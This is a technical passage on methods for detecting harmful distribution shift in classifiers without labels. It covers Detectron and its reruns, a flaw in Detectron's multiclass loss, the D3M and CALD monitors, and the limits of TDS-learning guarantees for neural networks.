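Each rate comes from 100 random batches and has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the small leads on CIFAR-10.1 with batches of 10 and 20 are weak evidence of a real difference. Detectron's advantage is clearest on Camelyon17 with small batches. On the heart data with batches of 50, the disagreement version did worse than a classifier trained to recognize test inputs.

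Like a TDS learner, Detectron rarely rejects an unshifted batch, but it has no guarantee like soundness. Given ten images from CIFAR-10.1, it raised no alarm in almost two thirds of cases, although the classifier's error rate had risen from 13% to 23%. A TDS learner with ε = 15% would have to reject such test sets with high probability.

The copies can also be used to reject single points, as in PQ learning. As Ginsberg and colleagues added copies, the classifier's accuracy rose on the images where all copies agreed with it, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. The first images rejected were often ones the classifier had misclassified.

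### Reruns and repairs

Detectron's results depend heavily on the network. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025), in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, reran it with a small convolutional network instead of the larger ResNet-18 used in the original image experiments. With the original settings, the disagreement version never detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1. On Camelyon17 it detected 10% of batches of 20 and none of the batches of 10 or 50, compared with 96% or more originally. Tuning the weight on disagreement raised the rate for batches of 50 to 50%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

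Ginsberg and colleagues warned that Detectron can miss harmful shifts if the model class is too simple. For example, if the true boundary is a curve and the class contains only straight lines, there may be no second classifier that fits the training data and disagrees on the test points. This may explain the failure on CIFAR-10.1, since the small network reached only about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is less convincing for Camelyon17, where networks of the same design reached about 92%.

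Another weakness is the loss function that Detectron uses to train its copies. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimizing this loss does not always maximize disagreement when there are more than two classes.

Suppose there are five classes, and around some input the training examples have half as much weight in the loss as the test points. A copy should disagree there, because it gains more on the test points than it loses on the training examples. But Detectron's loss favors spreading probability evenly over the other four labels, so it is smallest when the original label has probability 1/3 and each of the others has 1/6. The original label is still the most likely, so the copy agrees.

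Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the probability of the original label and ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. They tested it on the heart data with five levels of severity instead of two classes. AUROC, which here is the probability that a shifted batch gets a higher score than an unshifted one, rose from 0.82 to 0.91 for batches of 10 and from 0.91 to 0.98 for batches of 20.

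They also present a proof that the new loss doesn't have the flaw. In the five-class example, however, the new loss is also smallest when the original label has probability 1/3, and any division of the other 2/3 gives the same value. An even division still makes the copy agree, so the new loss allows disagreement but does not force it. With two classes, the old and new losses are identical, so this problem does not affect the original results on Camelyon17 and the heart data.

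### Monitoring newer models

Detectron needs the training data and a round of fine-tuning for every batch it checks. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which needs neither once the classifier is in use. The last layer of its network produces a probability distribution over predictions. D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, finds the set that disagrees most with the average prediction, and compares that disagreement with the values for unshifted batches.

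D3M is convenient, but on the three datasets above it detected fewer shifts than the disagreement version of Detectron in six of nine comparisons. This was despite D3M having a false-alarm limit of 10%, while the Detectron figures come from the original tests at 5%.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied D3M to models that use hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on growing shares of other age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the shift.

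The most recent of these experiments, from November 2026, concerns tabular foundation models, which take a table of labelled examples together with new rows and predict the missing labels without further training. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor called CALD for two of these models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2. CALD briefly fine-tunes the model's final layers to disagree with its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set from the training distribution. It raises an alarm if the loss on the labelled set ends up unusually low, because this means disagreement was easy to achieve.

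CALD was tested on 14 datasets with batches of 128 inputs. For images and text, another network first converted each input into a row of numbers. A shift counted as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven datasets.

With TabICL, CALD detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time, and the heart-disease shift 71% of the time. With TabPFN, it detected the Camelyon17 shift only 19% of the time. CALD also raised many alarms on harmless shifts. On a dataset of hospital readmissions among diabetes patients, it raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches with either model, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The definition of TDS learning also permits such rejections, but they would make a monitor tiresome to use.

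These detection rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted. They report that a fixed learning rate gave similar results on average. Their 15 baselines use no fine-tuning and do not include Detectron, so we can't tell from this experiment whether CALD or Detectron works better.

### Why the theorems do not cover neural networks

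Rejectron's error bound requires an exact ERM oracle to find the largest disagreement with the classifier that the training labels allow on the accepted test points. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find it. If gradient descent finds no network that disagrees with the classifier on a batch, a better search might still find one, and the classifier might be wrong on much of the batch.

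The limit on rejections fails if the class is too flexible for the size of the sample. A network that can fit every possible labelling of its n training inputs has a VC dimension d of at least n, so the rate √(d/n) is at least 1 and gives no guarantee. The effect appeared in Detectron, where the overtrained copies disagreed on nearly every input.

Comparing a batch with unshifted batches prevents too many rejections, at least for whole batches. If the settings are fixed in advance, an unshifted batch is unlikely to score higher than most of the comparison batches, whatever the network's VC dimension. With 50 comparison batches and a target of 5%, CALD's false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

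No such comparison can guarantee a limit on the errors for every possible shift, because an experiment measures detection only for the shifts it includes. CALD has a theorem about detecting severe shifts, but the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets for which Nguyen and colleagues checked it.

The polynomial filters of Goel, Chandrasekaran and their colleagues do not need an ERM oracle, but none of the experiments described here used them. They would be hard to run on images, because a polynomial of degree 4 in the 784 pixels of an EMNIST image has about 16 billion coefficients. The heart data have only nine features, which gives 715 coefficients, so a test there would take little compute. The guarantees would apply only if low-degree polynomials took extreme values on patient records as rarely as the theorems assume.
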